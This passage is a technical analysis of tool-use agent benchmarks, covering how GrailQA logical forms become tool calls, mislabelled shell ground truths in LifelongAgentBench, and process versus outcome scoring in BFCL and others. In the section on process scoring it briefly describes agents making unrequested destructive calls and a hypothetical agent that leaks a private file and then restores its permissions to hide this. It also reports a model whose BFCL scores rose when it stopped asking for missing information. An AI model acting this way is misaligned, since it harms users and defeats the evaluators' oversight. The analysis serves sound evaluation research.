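4. Crowd workers paraphrase the question and judge one another's paraphrases. This step removed 17.4% of them.
5. The program replaces the entities with others of a suitable kind, provided that the new logical form still has an answer.

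Gu and colleagues turned 4,969 approved logical forms into 64,331 questions. Each logical form existed before its questions and has an answer in the graph, so the questions are solvable by construction. But their wording is sometimes wrong. In a sample, 5.6% of the questions didn't match their logical forms, usually because someone had misread the direction of a relation.

Gu and colleagues write the logical forms as S-expressions, in which each operation is written in brackets, followed by its arguments. The table lists the main operations and the corresponding tool calls in the sequences Zheng and colleagues print. Here $u$ is a set of entities, $r$ a relation, $a$ a numerical attribute and $n$ a number.

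| S-expression | Meaning | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| `(JOIN r u)` | The entities that relation `r` links to a member of `u` | `get_relations`, then `get_neighbors` |
| `(R r)` | Relation `r` with its direction reversed | None of its own |
| `(AND u1 u2)` | The entities in both sets | `intersection` |
| `(COUNT u)` | The number of entities in `u` | `count` |
| `(ARGMAX u a)` | The member of `u` with the highest value of `a` | `get_attributes`, then `argmax` |
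| `(ARGMIN u a)` | The member of `u` with the lowest value of `a` | `get_attributes`, then `argmin` |
| `(LT a n)` | The entities whose value of `a` is below `n` | No matching tool |

The seven tools cannot handle the comparison in the last row because none of them can filter a set by a threshold. A benchmark that uses these tools therefore has to leave out GrailQA's 3,231 questions with comparisons, such as which bipropellant rocket engine has fewer than three chambers.

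Liu and colleagues drew on three Freebase question sets: GrailQA, ComplexWebQuestions and GraphQuestions. The S-expression annotations come from *ArcaneQA* (2022), which describes a system that builds a logical form as a series of small programs, each extending earlier ones. A sequence of tool calls has the same structure, because each call can use the variables that earlier calls produced.

### The talk-radio question, step by step

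The talk-radio question is Case 24 among the samples in LifelongAgentBench. It asks how much content about talk radio comes from "the person that produces weekend edition sunday". The agent receives two entities, Talk radio (`m.07dn1`) and the radio programme Weekend Edition Sunday (`m.0t4t10s`). Zheng and colleagues print the tool calls but not the S-expression. In GrailQA's notation, an expression that matches the calls is:

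```
(COUNT
  (AND
    (JOIN (R broadcast.genre.content) m.07dn1)
    (JOIN (R broadcast.producer.produces)
      (JOIN (R broadcast.content.producer) m.0t4t10s))))
```

The reversals follow from the definition of `JOIN`. Gu and colleagues treat a relation as a set of ordered pairs. The relation `broadcast.content.producer`, for example, contains pairs of a programme and its producer. `(JOIN r u)` looks for pairs whose second member is in `u` and returns the first members, so without the reversal it would go from a producer to programmes. The question needs the opposite direction, from Weekend Edition Sunday to its producer. The tool `get_neighbors` already goes from the first member to the second, so

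$$\texttt{get\_neighbors}(u, r) = \texttt{(JOIN (R r) u)}.$$

The conversion works from the innermost brackets outwards, and each intermediate set becomes a variable:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `get_relations(m.07dn1)` | The relations of Talk radio |
| `get_neighbors(m.07dn1, broadcast.genre.content)` | #0, the content in the talk-radio genre |
| `get_relations(m.0t4t10s)` | The relations of Weekend Edition Sunday |
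| `get_neighbors(m.0t4t10s, broadcast.content.producer)` | #1, whoever produces the programme |
| `get_relations(#1)` | The relations of #1 |
| `get_neighbors(#1, broadcast.producer.produces)` | #2, everything they produce |
| `intersection(#0, #2)` | #3, the talk-radio content among it |
| `count(#3)` | The answer |

GrailQA's expression for this question probably differs slightly. Gu and colleagues' published example also names the answer's class, "Theater", and intersects it with the rest of the expression. The tools have no operation for classes, and Zheng and colleagues' sequence has no such step. GrailQA's expression may also use a relation that points the other way, such as one from a programme to its genre, which would make one of the reversals unnecessary. The result would be the same if Freebase stores the link in both directions.

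The sequence follows the logical form rather than the English question, and the two differ slightly here. In the question, the content is "about" talk radio, but the calls find content whose genre is talk radio. A documentary about the history of talk radio would match the question's wording but might not be in #0. The question also refers to "the person", which implies one producer, but #1 contains every producer that Freebase lists for the programme.

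### How long the compiled sequences are

Case 19 in LifelongAgentBench is about as simple as a graph question can be. It asks which institution the National Wine Centre of Australia belongs to, and one link leads to the answer. Its ground-truth sequence still has two actions, `get_relations` and `get_neighbors`. In general, a sequence for a question with $\ell$ links, $i$ intersections, $s$ superlatives and $c$ counts has length

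$$L = 2\ell + i + 2s + c.$$

For the talk-radio question, the formula gives $2 \times 3 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 8$. It also gives the right length for the other seven graph samples that Zheng and colleagues print, and for AgentBench's rocket-engine demonstration.

A question with only two links and one intersection therefore meets AgentBench's minimum of five calls. The minimum still excludes every question with a single relation, and these make up 69% of GrailQA. Liu and colleagues ended up with 1,663 questions from their three sources. They describe using the first 500 for evaluation, but their overview of the benchmark lists only 20 for development and 150 for testing.

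Zheng and colleagues kept sequences of 2 to 9 actions and aimed for equal numbers of each length. Their results by length include a count of available questions, which adds up to 30,729 and is probably the number of GrailQA questions they could convert:

| Actions in the sequence | Questions available | Solved without earlier examples | Solved with 16 earlier examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,114 | 48% | 84% |
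| 3 | 1,481 | 52% | 72% |
| 4 | 7,067 | 56% | 78% |
| 5 | 1,740 | 16% | 44% |
| 6 | 626 | 14% | 14% |
| 7 | 592 | 4% | 8% |
| 8 | 63 | 8% | 8% |
| 9 | 46 | 11% | 17% |

The benchmark has 396 graph tasks, which equals 50 for each length from 2 to 8 plus all 46 of length 9. The success rates are consistent with this split, since those up to length 8 are all multiples of 2% and those for length 9 correspond to 5 and 8 questions out of 46. With samples this small, a gap of a few percentage points between two lengths means little.

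Longer action sequences are harder, but difficulty does not rise steadily with length. Without earlier examples, questions with four actions were no harder than those with two, but the success rate fell from 56% at four actions to 16% at five. By the formula, a four-action sequence has either two links or one link and a superlative. A five-action sequence has two links and either an intersection or a count, or one link with both a superlative and a count, though this last combination would make an odd question. The fall may therefore come from having to combine two sets rather than from the extra action itself.

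Before using the sequences, Zheng and colleagues ran each query on "a synthetic knowledge graph" and also checked those with 7 to 9 steps by hand. Running a query this way can show that it is well formed and follows the intended links, but not that Freebase contains the facts the question needs. For that, the benchmark depends on GrailQA, where the program kept only logical forms with an answer.

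### The mislabelled shell samples

Zheng and colleagues print 26 sample tasks, each with an instruction, a "Ground Truth Action" and a skill list. For the database and graph samples, the action is a solution. For example, a task to delete certain rows comes with the matching `DELETE` statement. The eight shell samples, Cases 11 to 18, are different:

| Case | What the agent has to do | What the printed "Ground Truth Action" does |
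|---|---|---|
| 11 | Create three files in `/tmp` with mode 600 | Deletes the three files |
| 12 | Give `/var/webapp` to the user `webadmin` and set its permissions | Creates the directory and some files in it |
| 13 | Edit an Nginx web-server configuration | Writes the unedited configuration |
| 14 | Create a group, add `testuser` and give the group a project directory | Creates `testuser` and the directory |
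| 15 | Remove two files and all empty directories from `/tmp/cleanup` | Creates the files and directories |
| 16 | Create the `devteam` group, its directory and a log | Creates the three users |
| 17 | Copy a file to two places and log the backup | Creates the file, some directories and an empty log |
| 18 | Register the shell `/bin/zsh`, make it `testuser`'s login shell, and set up a group and a shared directory | Creates `testuser` with Bash and removes `/bin/zsh` from the list of shells |

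All of these commands make sense as preparation, and none of them solves its task. In Case 18 the agent has to add `/bin/zsh` to a list, so the set-up first makes sure it isn't already there. Case 15 also creates a log file that the instruction doesn't mention. The file keeps its directory from being empty, so a checker could detect the mistake if an agent deleted everything in `/tmp/cleanup`.

The skill lists support the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues derive a shell task's skills from the commands needed to solve it, so the list should match the ground-truth sequence. In five of the eight samples, none of the printed commands appear in the skill list. Case 11 prints `rm` but lists `chmod`, `sleep` and `touch`, which an agent would use to create the files. In Case 12, the skill list includes `useradd` because the printed commands never create the user `webadmin`, so the agent has to.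 In Case 16, all the printed commands are `useradd`, which is missing from the skill list because the users exist before the agent starts.

The likeliest explanation is that Zheng and colleagues printed the initialization commands under the wrong label, and the fields of the released dataset fit this. OpenJarvis' *lifelong_agent* loads that dataset, and the companion code that runs the shell tasks reads two fields from it, `initialization_command_item` for the set-up commands and `evaluation_command_item` for the check. OpenJarvis has no reference to a field for shell-task solutions, although its code for graph tasks does use a recorded list of actions. This isn't proof, because the dataset could contain solutions in fields that OpenJarvis doesn't use.

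The mistake doesn't affect LifelongAgentBench's success rates, because the evaluation script determines those. But an agent trained to imitate Case 11 would learn to delete files when asked to create them, and a score based on matching the printed commands would reward the same error.

It also leaves the stated length of 9 to 12 commands without support from the samples. Case 11 fits, because creating three files, setting their permissions and pausing after each takes nine commands. Case 12 seems to need only four:

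```
useradd webadmin
chown -R webadmin /var/webapp
find /var/webapp -type d -exec chmod 750 {} +
find /var/webapp -type f -exec chmod 640 {} +
```

These commands create the user, transfer ownership of the directory and its contents, and set permissions separately for directories and files. They use exactly the three commands in the task's skill list, `useradd`, `chown` and `find`, with `chmod` running inside `find`. DeepSeek-R1's solution may have been longer, perhaps with commands to inspect the result, or Case 12 may come from the shorter tasks that Zheng and colleagues later dropped.

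## Scoring an agent against the ground-truth sequence

A benchmark can grade an agent on process, by checking whether it took the recorded steps, or on outcome, by checking whether it got the result. LifelongAgentBench (Zheng et al.) scores only outcomes, using an evaluation script for shell tasks and an answer comparison for graph questions, even though it defines success as "correct action sequences completing the task". An agent that completes the `devteam` task with commands other than the recorded ones still passes.

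The distinction is less clear in one of Zheng and colleagues' error cases, where a database agent had to list ten insurance policies, starting from the sixth most recent. Its first query returned four rows. The agent noticed, changed the limit to ten and submitted the ten rows it got back. The framework marked the answer wrong, and Zheng and colleagues blame the faulty first query, which used up an extra interaction. But their framework is supposed to compare the submitted rows with the correct ones, and that comparison doesn't include earlier queries. The submitted rows probably differed from the recorded ones. For example, if several policies share a date, the database may return them in any order, and row order counts, according to the agent's prompt.

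### How many sequences give the same answer

The strictest process score passes an agent only if its calls are identical to the recorded ones. Case 22 in LifelongAgentBench shows the problem. It asks which fictional character Trevor Von Eeden and Marv Wolfman both created, and the recorded sequence has five calls (with the relation's name shortened here):

```
get_relations(Von Eeden)
get_neighbors(Von Eeden, characters_created)   -> #0
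get_relations(Wolfman)
get_neighbors(Wolfman, characters_created)     -> #1
intersection(#0, #1)
```

Each creator has a branch of two calls, which must stay in order. The branches don't depend on each other, so the agent can interleave them in $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ ways. It can also write the intersection as `(#0, #1)` or `(#1, #0)`, which makes 12 sequences that give the same answer.

Case 25 asks for a semi-firm cheese made from the milk of two animals, and has three branches of two calls each. These calls can interleave in $6!/(2!\,2!\,2!) = 90$ ways. The agent then needs two intersections. It can start with any of three pairs of sets and write each intersection in two ways, for $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ variants. That gives $90 \times 12 = 1{,}080$ sequences if both intersections come at the end.

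The agent may also intersect two sets before it has fetched the third. For a given pair, the two branches and their intersection take five calls, which the agent can make in 6 orders. The two calls of the remaining branch fit among them in $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ ways, and the last intersection always comes at the end. Each pair therefore allows $6 \times 21 = 126$ orders. With three pairs and four ways of writing the intersections, there are $3 \times 126 \times 4 = 1{,}512$ sequences.

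The same counting works for the other graph samples that Zheng and colleagues print:

| Sample | Structure | Sequences of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Cases 19, 20, 21 and 23 | One chain of calls | 1 each |
| Case 22 | Two branches of two calls, one intersection | 12 |
| Case 24 (talk radio) | Branches of two and four calls, one intersection, one count | 30 |
| Case 26 | Two branches of four calls, one intersection | 140 |
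| Case 25 | Three branches of two calls, two intersections | 1,512 |

These counts leave out detours and alternative relations that lead to the same entities.

Only sequences with at least five calls can have branches. About 90% of the GrailQA questions available to LifelongAgentBench have shorter sequences, so their calls have only one possible order. However, 246 of the 396 graph tasks in LifelongAgentBench have five or more calls, as do all graph questions in AgentBench.

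Agents don't choose among the valid orders at random, so the counts are not rejection rates. An agent that takes the entities in the order given and finishes one branch before starting the next would reproduce Case 22 exactly. The same agent would probably fail on Case 25, because the recorded solution first intersects the second and third sets, while most agents would start with the first two.

Shell tasks allow even more freedom. The eight commands given earlier for the `devteam` task work in 618 orders, as long as the group exists before anyone joins it, the directory exists before the commands that use it, and the log comes after all three users have joined. The agent can also replace most of the commands with others.

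### Measuring similarity instead of identity

A softer score measures how much the agent's text resembles the recorded text. Lin and colleagues had people judge the commands for NL2Bash, and a small example shows why text overlap is a poor substitute. Suppose the recorded command is `chmod 600 notes.txt`, which makes a file private, and the score is the F1 of the words in the two commands:

| Agent's command | Effect | Word F1 |
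|---|---|---|
| `chmod u=rw,go= notes.txt` | The same as the recorded command | 0.67 |
| `chmod 660 notes.txt` | Also lets the group read and write the file | 0.67 |

Each command shares two of its three words with the recorded one, so the right and the wrong command get the same score.

For whole sequences, *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) uses three measures of agreement with a reference. Tool-set F1 compares the two sets of calls and ignores order. Sequence similarity takes the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both, and divides its length by that of the longer sequence. Prefix match measures how much of the reference the agent reproduces before it first deviates. Here are the first two for three runs on Case 22, comparing complete calls with their arguments:

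| Run | Answer | Sequence similarity | Tool-set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfman's branch first | Right | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Recorded order, but `intersection(#1, #0)` | Right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recorded order, but a wrong relation for Wolfman | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Sequence similarity scores the wrong run higher than one of the correct runs. Tool-set F1 doesn't penalize the swapped branches, but it also doesn't distinguish a harmless change in the intersection from a wrong relation. Prefix match gives the first run 0 because its first call differs from the ground truth. Comparing only tool names would give all three runs, including the wrong one, a perfect score.

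*AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, pairs the agent's calls with the recorded calls more carefully. Its rule for allowing a pair can require identical arguments, require only that the recorded arguments appear among the agent's, or ignore arguments. The software then looks for the largest set $M$ of allowed pairs in which no call appears twice. Precision is the size of $M$ divided by the number of the agent's calls, and recall is the size of $M$ divided by the number of recorded calls.

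Pairing each call with the first available match can miss pairs. Suppose the record contains `ls` with no arguments and `ls` for `/etc`, and extra arguments are allowed. The agent's `ls` for `/etc` fits both recorded calls, but its plain `ls` fits only the first. If the software pairs the agent's `/etc` call with the recorded plain `ls`, the agent's plain `ls` is left unmatched. Searching for the largest set of pairs avoids this.

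Ignoring order is still not enough for graph questions because variables are numbered in order of creation. In the talk-radio question, an agent that explores Weekend Edition Sunday first makes the same queries as the record, but its #0 is the producer instead of the talk-radio content. Only five of its eight calls then match literally, for an F1 of 0.625. To fix this, a scorer could replace each variable with the query that produced it, but it would also have to treat the two ways of writing an intersection as equal. It would then be comparing the meaning of the final queries, so it could instead run both and compare the answers.

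*M^3-Bench* (2025) instead compares calls by the similarity of their text, as measured by a language encoder. It pairs only calls to the same tool and ignores order within a step. Text similarity tolerates differences in wording, but in a shell a very small difference, such as 600 instead of 660, can matter a great deal.

A reference can also record several solutions. *AuditKIT* scores the agent against whichever listed route fits best. Such a list might cover all the valid routes for Case 22, but is unlikely to for Case 25 or a shell task. The toolkit's documentation also cautions that these scores measure agreement with a reference, and that they are biased upward because the software picks the route after the run, based on what the agent did.

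### The two checks in the Berkeley leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models call functions, combining a check of the result with a loose check of the process. Its multi-turn part has 800 conversations in which a scripted user makes a series of requests and the model carries them out on simulated services, such as a file system or a trading account. Each turn has recorded calls.

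Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, describe the checker from its code. It runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the recorded calls on another, then applies two tests after each turn $k$:

$$S_k^{\text{agent}} = S_k^{\text{ref}} \quad \text{and} \quad O_k^{\text{ref}} \subseteq O_{1 \ldots k}^{\text{agent}}.$$

In the first, state-based test, $S_k$ is the visible state of the services after the turn. In the second, response-based test, $O_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the collection of results that the recorded calls returned in this turn. The results the agent has received so far must include all of these, in any order. A turn also fails if the record contains calls and the agent made none.

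The response check is needed because a lookup doesn't change the state. It also makes some recorded steps compulsory. Suppose the recorded solution lists a directory before deleting a file, and the user has already named the file. An agent that deletes it directly reaches the right state but fails because it never receives the listing. Listing the directory three times before deleting the file would pass, since extra calls don't affect the result unless they change the final state.

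BFCL's code contains a check on the order of calls, but the developers have disabled it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore overstates the requirement when it describes BFCL as requiring a step-by-step match with the reference. The paper is right that some valid routes fail. For instance, an agent that completes a job one turn before the script expects it fails the state check for that turn, even if everything is correct at the end. Liu and Han also found 31 conversations with faulty answer keys.

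### Credit for milestones

Subgoals offer a way to give partial credit without prescribing the calls. Someone splits the task into $K$ conditions $g_1, \dots, g_K$, and $f(s, g_k)$ is 1 if state $s$ satisfies condition $g_k$ and 0 otherwise. The agent's progress after $t$ steps is then

$$p_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k).$$

This is the progress rate of AgentBoard, a benchmark that Ma, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. The `devteam` task might have six conditions: the group exists, it has the three members, the directory exists, the directory belongs to the group, its mode is correct, and the log contains the group's details. An agent that gets everything right except the mode scores 5/6 instead of 0. The formula uses the best state so far, so an agent that later deletes the directory keeps its credit. The progress rate therefore can't replace a check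 of the final state.

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) builds on this approach in TAE-Bench, a set of 191 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, images and other files. In one example, an agent auditing an expense claim has to find the claimed amount in a spreadsheet, the amount paid on a photographed receipt and the reimbursement rule in a policy document. Each task has an evidence graph whose nodes are facts, intermediate results or required states. Every node has an automatic check. The agent gets the same credit for finding the receipt's total whether it looks at the photograph, uses text recognition or writes a script.

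A call counts as effective if it is the first to satisfy a node, or if a later effective call used what it produced. The effective interaction rate of a successful run is $U/T$, where $U$ is the number of effective calls and $T$ is the number of calls excluding the final submission. On one task that both models solved, GPT-6.1 Sol made three calls and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 15, with two effective calls each.

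To build the graphs, several people solved each task independently, and others merged their findings into graphs averaging 62 nodes. Liu, Tan and colleagues put the cost of the whole benchmark, including the evaluation of 27 models, at about $12,000. They also note that a graph may omit useful exploration, so an ineffective call isn't necessarily wasted.

A simpler measure compares the number of steps with the length of the recorded solution. This works fairly well for graph questions, where the recorded sequence has few or no wasted calls. It is of little use in a shell, because an agent can put many commands into one block and the recorded solution may be longer than necessary. Taking fewer steps also doesn't make an agent better. On the harder group of TAE-Bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 22.6 calls and solved 41.9% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 34.2 calls and solved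 60.5%. Step counts are more useful for estimating costs. Kovalenko and Redchych found that, depending on the model, surplus steps accounted for 2% to 28% of the input tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

### How often automatic scoring rejects valid runs

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks and compared the experts' judgments with the official verdicts. The first two benchmarks in the table use fixed rules, and the other two use language models as judges.

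| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | Verdicts the experts disagreed with |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

For τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, eight of the 11 errors were valid runs that the benchmark rejected and three were bad runs that it passed. In one rejected run, the agent took all five expected actions and the database ended in the correct state. The user had cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the checker looked for the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

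For BFCL, Vaghasiya and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of error, so at most 20% of the 200 runs were valid but wrongly rejected. Some of the errors come from comparing states too strictly, such as failing a run over a difference in punctuation. A benchmark that required identical sequences would presumably reject more valid runs, but the audit doesn't test this. It also used only one agent per benchmark, and an agent that behaves differently could produce a different error rate.

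Studies of other benchmarks have found similar results. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collected expert judgments on more than 1,300 web-agent runs and found that rule-based evaluation tends to reject many valid ones, which makes some agents look worse than they are. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), exact rules gave 19 models an average score of 71.05%. Adding two language models as judges raised the average to 75.02%, partly because the rules had rejected answers that used the right value but didn't copy the expected text exactly.

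Liu and Han's results suggest how often a different route leads to exactly the recorded state. Some BFCL conversations leave out a function that the recorded solution needs. For example, if the function for moving a file is missing, an agent can copy the file and delete the original. Liu and Han replayed such attempts where the agent had started from the recorded state. Depending on the model, 14% to 24% ended in the same state as the recorded solution. A scorer that required the recorded call would reject all of these.

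### Language models as judges

A language model can read a whole run and judge whether its differences from the recorded sequence matter. *ALRM* (2026), a study of robot arms controlled by language models, gives a language model the instruction, the recorded sequence and the agent's sequence, and asks it for a score from 0 to 2. It uses this method because an instruction such as moving all objects into a basket can be carried out in many correct orders. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) objects to single reference sequences for the same reason, and proposes having a language model assess whether a run is logically sound, even if it departs from the recorded path.

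These judgments are less reproducible than a script's. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on LiveMCPBench 23 times, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If each of the 95 tasks had an independent 69.4% chance of passing, matching the average score, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. Part of the variation comes from the agent, which acts differently in each run. But the judge also writes new criteria for each task in every run, so the same behaviour can pass in one run and fail in the next. Fixing the criteria in advance would remove that source of variation.

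Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In *ToolFailBench*, agreement between the two judges, corrected for chance, was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.65 between either judge and the exact rules. The judges may classify the answers more accurately than the rules do, or they may share the same biases. Only human judgments can settle which explanation is right. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received exactly the same information as the judge, so differences in evidence could not explain any disagreement.

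Vaghasiya and colleagues restrict the judge's role in their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Scripts check the facts first, and a language model assesses only qualities that scripts can't test, such as whether the agent explained itself adequately. The judge can't overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts agreed with those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, and all 19 disagreements were valid runs that it rejected. Agreement was higher than for the other four benchmarks, but the tasks and models differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method.

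### The argument for process scoring

*TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for concentrating on final results and overlooking what the agent did along the way. The argument for scoring the process can be set out like this:

1. A verdict on the outcome treats a near miss like a complete failure, and process scoring gives partial credit.
2. A verdict on the outcome doesn't show where a run went wrong, and process scoring does.
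3. Some steps are harmful or required whatever the final result, and only process scoring detects them.
4. Therefore benchmarks should compare an agent's steps with a recorded solution.

Partial credit is most useful on hard tasks. When a model solves only 4% of the seven-action graph questions, as in LifelongAgentBench, the success rate gives almost no information about how far it got on the other 96%. One objection is that recorded steps are a poor unit of progress. In Case 22, an agent can earn two of the five steps by calling `get_relations` on the two entities in the question, which takes no insight. Crediting subgoals instead, such as obtaining the set of Wolfman's characters, answers this objection well but gives up on matching the recorded calls. It also leaves open how much credit each subgoal should get, which is a reason to report progress separately from success, as Liu, Tan and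 colleagues do.

**Locating errors** helps developers decide what to fix. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed runs and marked the first subtask that went wrong in each. It then changed the tools and environments to prevent the common failures, for example by having the environment do calculations that agents often got wrong. With the same models, average success rates rose by between 6.7% and 12.5%. But the first deviation from a recorded sequence may not be an error, as the swapped branches in Case 22 show, or it may be one that the agent soon corrects, like the wrong limit in the insurance query.

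Song and colleagues avoid both problems by recording only which subtasks depend on which others, not a complete order, and by ignoring mistakes that the agent corrects without affecting the result. This required people to annotate the runs. Automatically comparing each run with one recorded sequence would take much less work but would often point to the wrong step.

**Harmful steps** are the strongest reason to look at the process. An agent could make a private file readable by everyone, copy it elsewhere on the network and then restore the original permissions, and the machine's files would look untouched. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed BFCL runs and counted destructive calls that the user hadn't requested, such as deleting files, sending messages or placing orders. When they counted runs with such calls as failures, the score of the leading model among 11 fell by 14.5 percentage points,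 although the models' ranking hardly changed.

Whether a deletion is harmful depends on whether the user asked for it, so a list of forbidden actions isn't enough to identify harmful steps. Kovalenko and Redchych use the recorded calls to determine what the user requested. But if the recorded solution moves a file and the agent instead copies it and deletes the original, their rule wrongly counts the deletion as unrequested. The end state is the same, so the rule would need an explicit exception for equivalent routes.

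**Required steps** show most clearly why the recorded sequence can be a bad standard. Many people would want an agent to ask before it deletes their files or spends their money. In BFCL's basic category, 322 of the 734 recorded turns include a destructive action, and none of the recorded solutions includes a request for confirmation first. The scripted user can't answer such a question, so an agent that stops to ask fails the turn.

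BFCL also has conversations in which the user leaves out necessary information and the agent should ask for it. The recorded solution for that turn is empty. The developers originally checked that the agent made no calls in that turn, but they removed the check after eight days, and the current checker skips the turn. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 percentage points, with no detectable change in its ability to tell when information was missing.

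Restoring the old check would not solve this problem, because an agent may sensibly look something up before it asks. Liu and Han studied 223 turns with missing information. Qwen3.8-Max refrained from changing anything on 149 of them, and on 132 of those 149 it first looked something up. A strict match with the empty record would fail all 132. Liu and Han instead check whether the agent attempted an action that changes the environment, and they compare this with what it does on the same request when nothing is missing. An agent that always acts and one that always holds back both score 50%. They use the recorded solution only to identify the relevant turn and the kind of action at stake, so the agent can choose its own sequence of calls.

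## What a skill list is and what agents are offered

Each LifelongAgentBench task comes with a skill list. For a task that creates three private files with a pause after each, the list is `chmod`, `sleep` and `touch`. The list labels the task for researchers, and the agent doesn't appear to see it, since the prompts that Zheng and colleagues print don't include it. It also differs from the action set, which contains the actions the agent can take. Since 2025, "skill" has also been used in work on agents to mean a file of written instructions that an agent can open while it works.

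| Term | Example | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill label | `chmod` in a shell task's skill list | Researchers, to describe and select tasks |
| Action set | Any Bash code, or seven graph tools | The agent, at every step |
| Written skill | A folder with instructions and scripts for a kind of data analysis | The agent, if it opens the folder |

### Labels and the relatedness formula

Zheng and colleagues define 29 shell skills, and each is the name of a Bash command. Grouped by purpose, they are:

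- files and directories: `cat`, `cd`, `cp`, `find`, `ln`, `ls`, `mkdir`, `mv`, `rm`, `touch`;
- ownership and permissions: `chgrp`, `chmod`, `chown`;
- accounts and groups: `addgroup`, `chage`, `chsh`, `gpasswd`, `groupadd`, `useradd`, `usermod`;
- text: `awk`, `echo`, `grep`, `sed`, `tee`, `vi`, `wc`;
- control: `exit`, `sleep`.

For graph questions, the skills are the seven query tools. For database tasks, they are 22 features of SQL, such as sorting by a single column or nesting one query in another.

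The purpose of the labels is to measure how closely two tasks are related, because a benchmark of lifelong learning needs tasks that can help with one another. Let $S_m$ and $S_n$ be the skill lists of tasks $m$ and $n$. The proportion of each list that the two tasks share is

$$a_m = \frac{|S_m \cap S_n|}{|S_m|}, \qquad a_n = \frac{|S_m \cap S_n|}{|S_n|},$$

and the relatedness of the tasks is the harmonic mean of these proportions:

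$$r_{m,n} = \frac{2\,a_m a_n}{a_m + a_n}.$$

The task in Case 14 is to create a new group with its own project directory, and its list has five skills: `addgroup`, `chgrp`, `chmod`, `find` and `usermod`. Case 16, the `devteam` task, has eight: `addgroup`, `chgrp`, `chmod`, `echo`, `mkdir`, `tee`, `touch` and `usermod`. The two lists share four skills, which is 4/5 = 0.8 of the first list and 4/8 = 0.5 of the second. The relatedness is therefore $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 / 1.3 \approx 0.62$.

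The formula simplifies to twice the number of shared skills divided by the combined length of the two lists, here 8/13. This is the same calculation as F1 for two sets of answers. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller proportion, so a short list doesn't count as closely related to every long list that includes it. If a task's only skill is one of another task's twelve, the proportions are 1 and 1/12. Their ordinary average is 0.54, but their harmonic mean is 0.15.

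Zheng and colleagues also use the labels to decide which tasks to generate. They first choose the skills a task should involve, favoring those that have appeared in fewer tasks so far. They don't give the exact probabilities, but if these were inversely proportional to frequency, a skill with 20 appearances would be ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 200. For the database tasks, they also required every skill to appear at least 20 times among the 500 they kept. This prevents tasks that share no skills with the rest, but the mix of skills doesn't reflect how often people use each command or SQL feature.

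### What the labels measure

The published lists contain several inconsistencies. The main text gives `ps` and `top`, which show running processes, as examples of the 29 shell skills, but the full table omits both and still has 29 entries. The table also prints `argmax` twice among the graph skills and leaves out `argmin`. More importantly, Zheng and colleagues say that a graph question's skills are the actions in its ground-truth sequence. All eight sequences they print use `get_relations`, and two use `get_attributes`, yet neither tool appears in any of the eight skill lists. Leaving out `get_relations` may be reasonable, because it comes before every `get_neighbors` and including it would only make all questions look more alike.

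A deeper problem is that the shell labels depend on which solution DeepSeek-R1 happened to write. The eight commands given earlier for the `devteam` task use seven different programs, five of which are among the eight skills in the task's official list. The two solutions therefore have a relatedness of only $2 \times 5/(7 + 8) \approx 0.67$, although they solve the same task, partly because `addgroup` and `groupadd` both create a group but count as separate skills. Case 16 has a higher relatedness, 0.8, to Case 18, a different task that also involves a `devteam` group and a shared directory.

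The labels don't always match what a task needs. Case 18 lists `chage`, which changes when a password expires, but the instruction doesn't mention passwords. Case 12 requires changing permissions, but its list lacks `chmod`, probably because the program that extracted the labels missed commands running inside `find`.

These errors affect the relatedness scores. Cases 12 and 14 both ask the agent to change the ownership of a whole web directory and then set separate permissions for files and directories, but they share only `find`, so their relatedness score is 0.25. Case 15 (deleting temporary files) and Case 17 (backing up a file) share `echo`, `find`, `ls` and `mkdir`, and score 0.53.

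The skill labels for graph questions don't depend on the subject. Case 22 asks about comic-book characters and Case 25 about cheese, but both lists consist of `get_neighbors` and `intersection`, so their relatedness is 1.0. Every answerable question needs `get_neighbors`, and no GrailQA question uses more than one function such as `count`. Under the convention in the printed samples, this leaves eight possible skill lists for 396 questions: `get_neighbors` with or without `intersection`, combined with `count`, `argmax`, `argmin` or none of these. Any two questions therefore have a relatedness of at least 0.4.

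A high score between the comics and cheese questions makes some sense, because both require fetching several sets and intersecting them, and an agent that has seen this done once may find it easier the next time. But the agent also has to choose the right relation from a list of unfamiliar names, and an example about comics doesn't help it find the relation from goat's milk to cheese. The labels describe the structure of the solution but don't account for the difficulty of choosing relations.

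Zheng and colleagues don't report testing whether an earlier task helps more when its relatedness to the current one is higher, and they choose earlier examples for the prompt by how recent they are. Until someone runs this test, the labels are best read as a record of which commands or tools one solution used. This record is enough to check that a benchmark covers many commands, but not to show that two tasks require the same ability.

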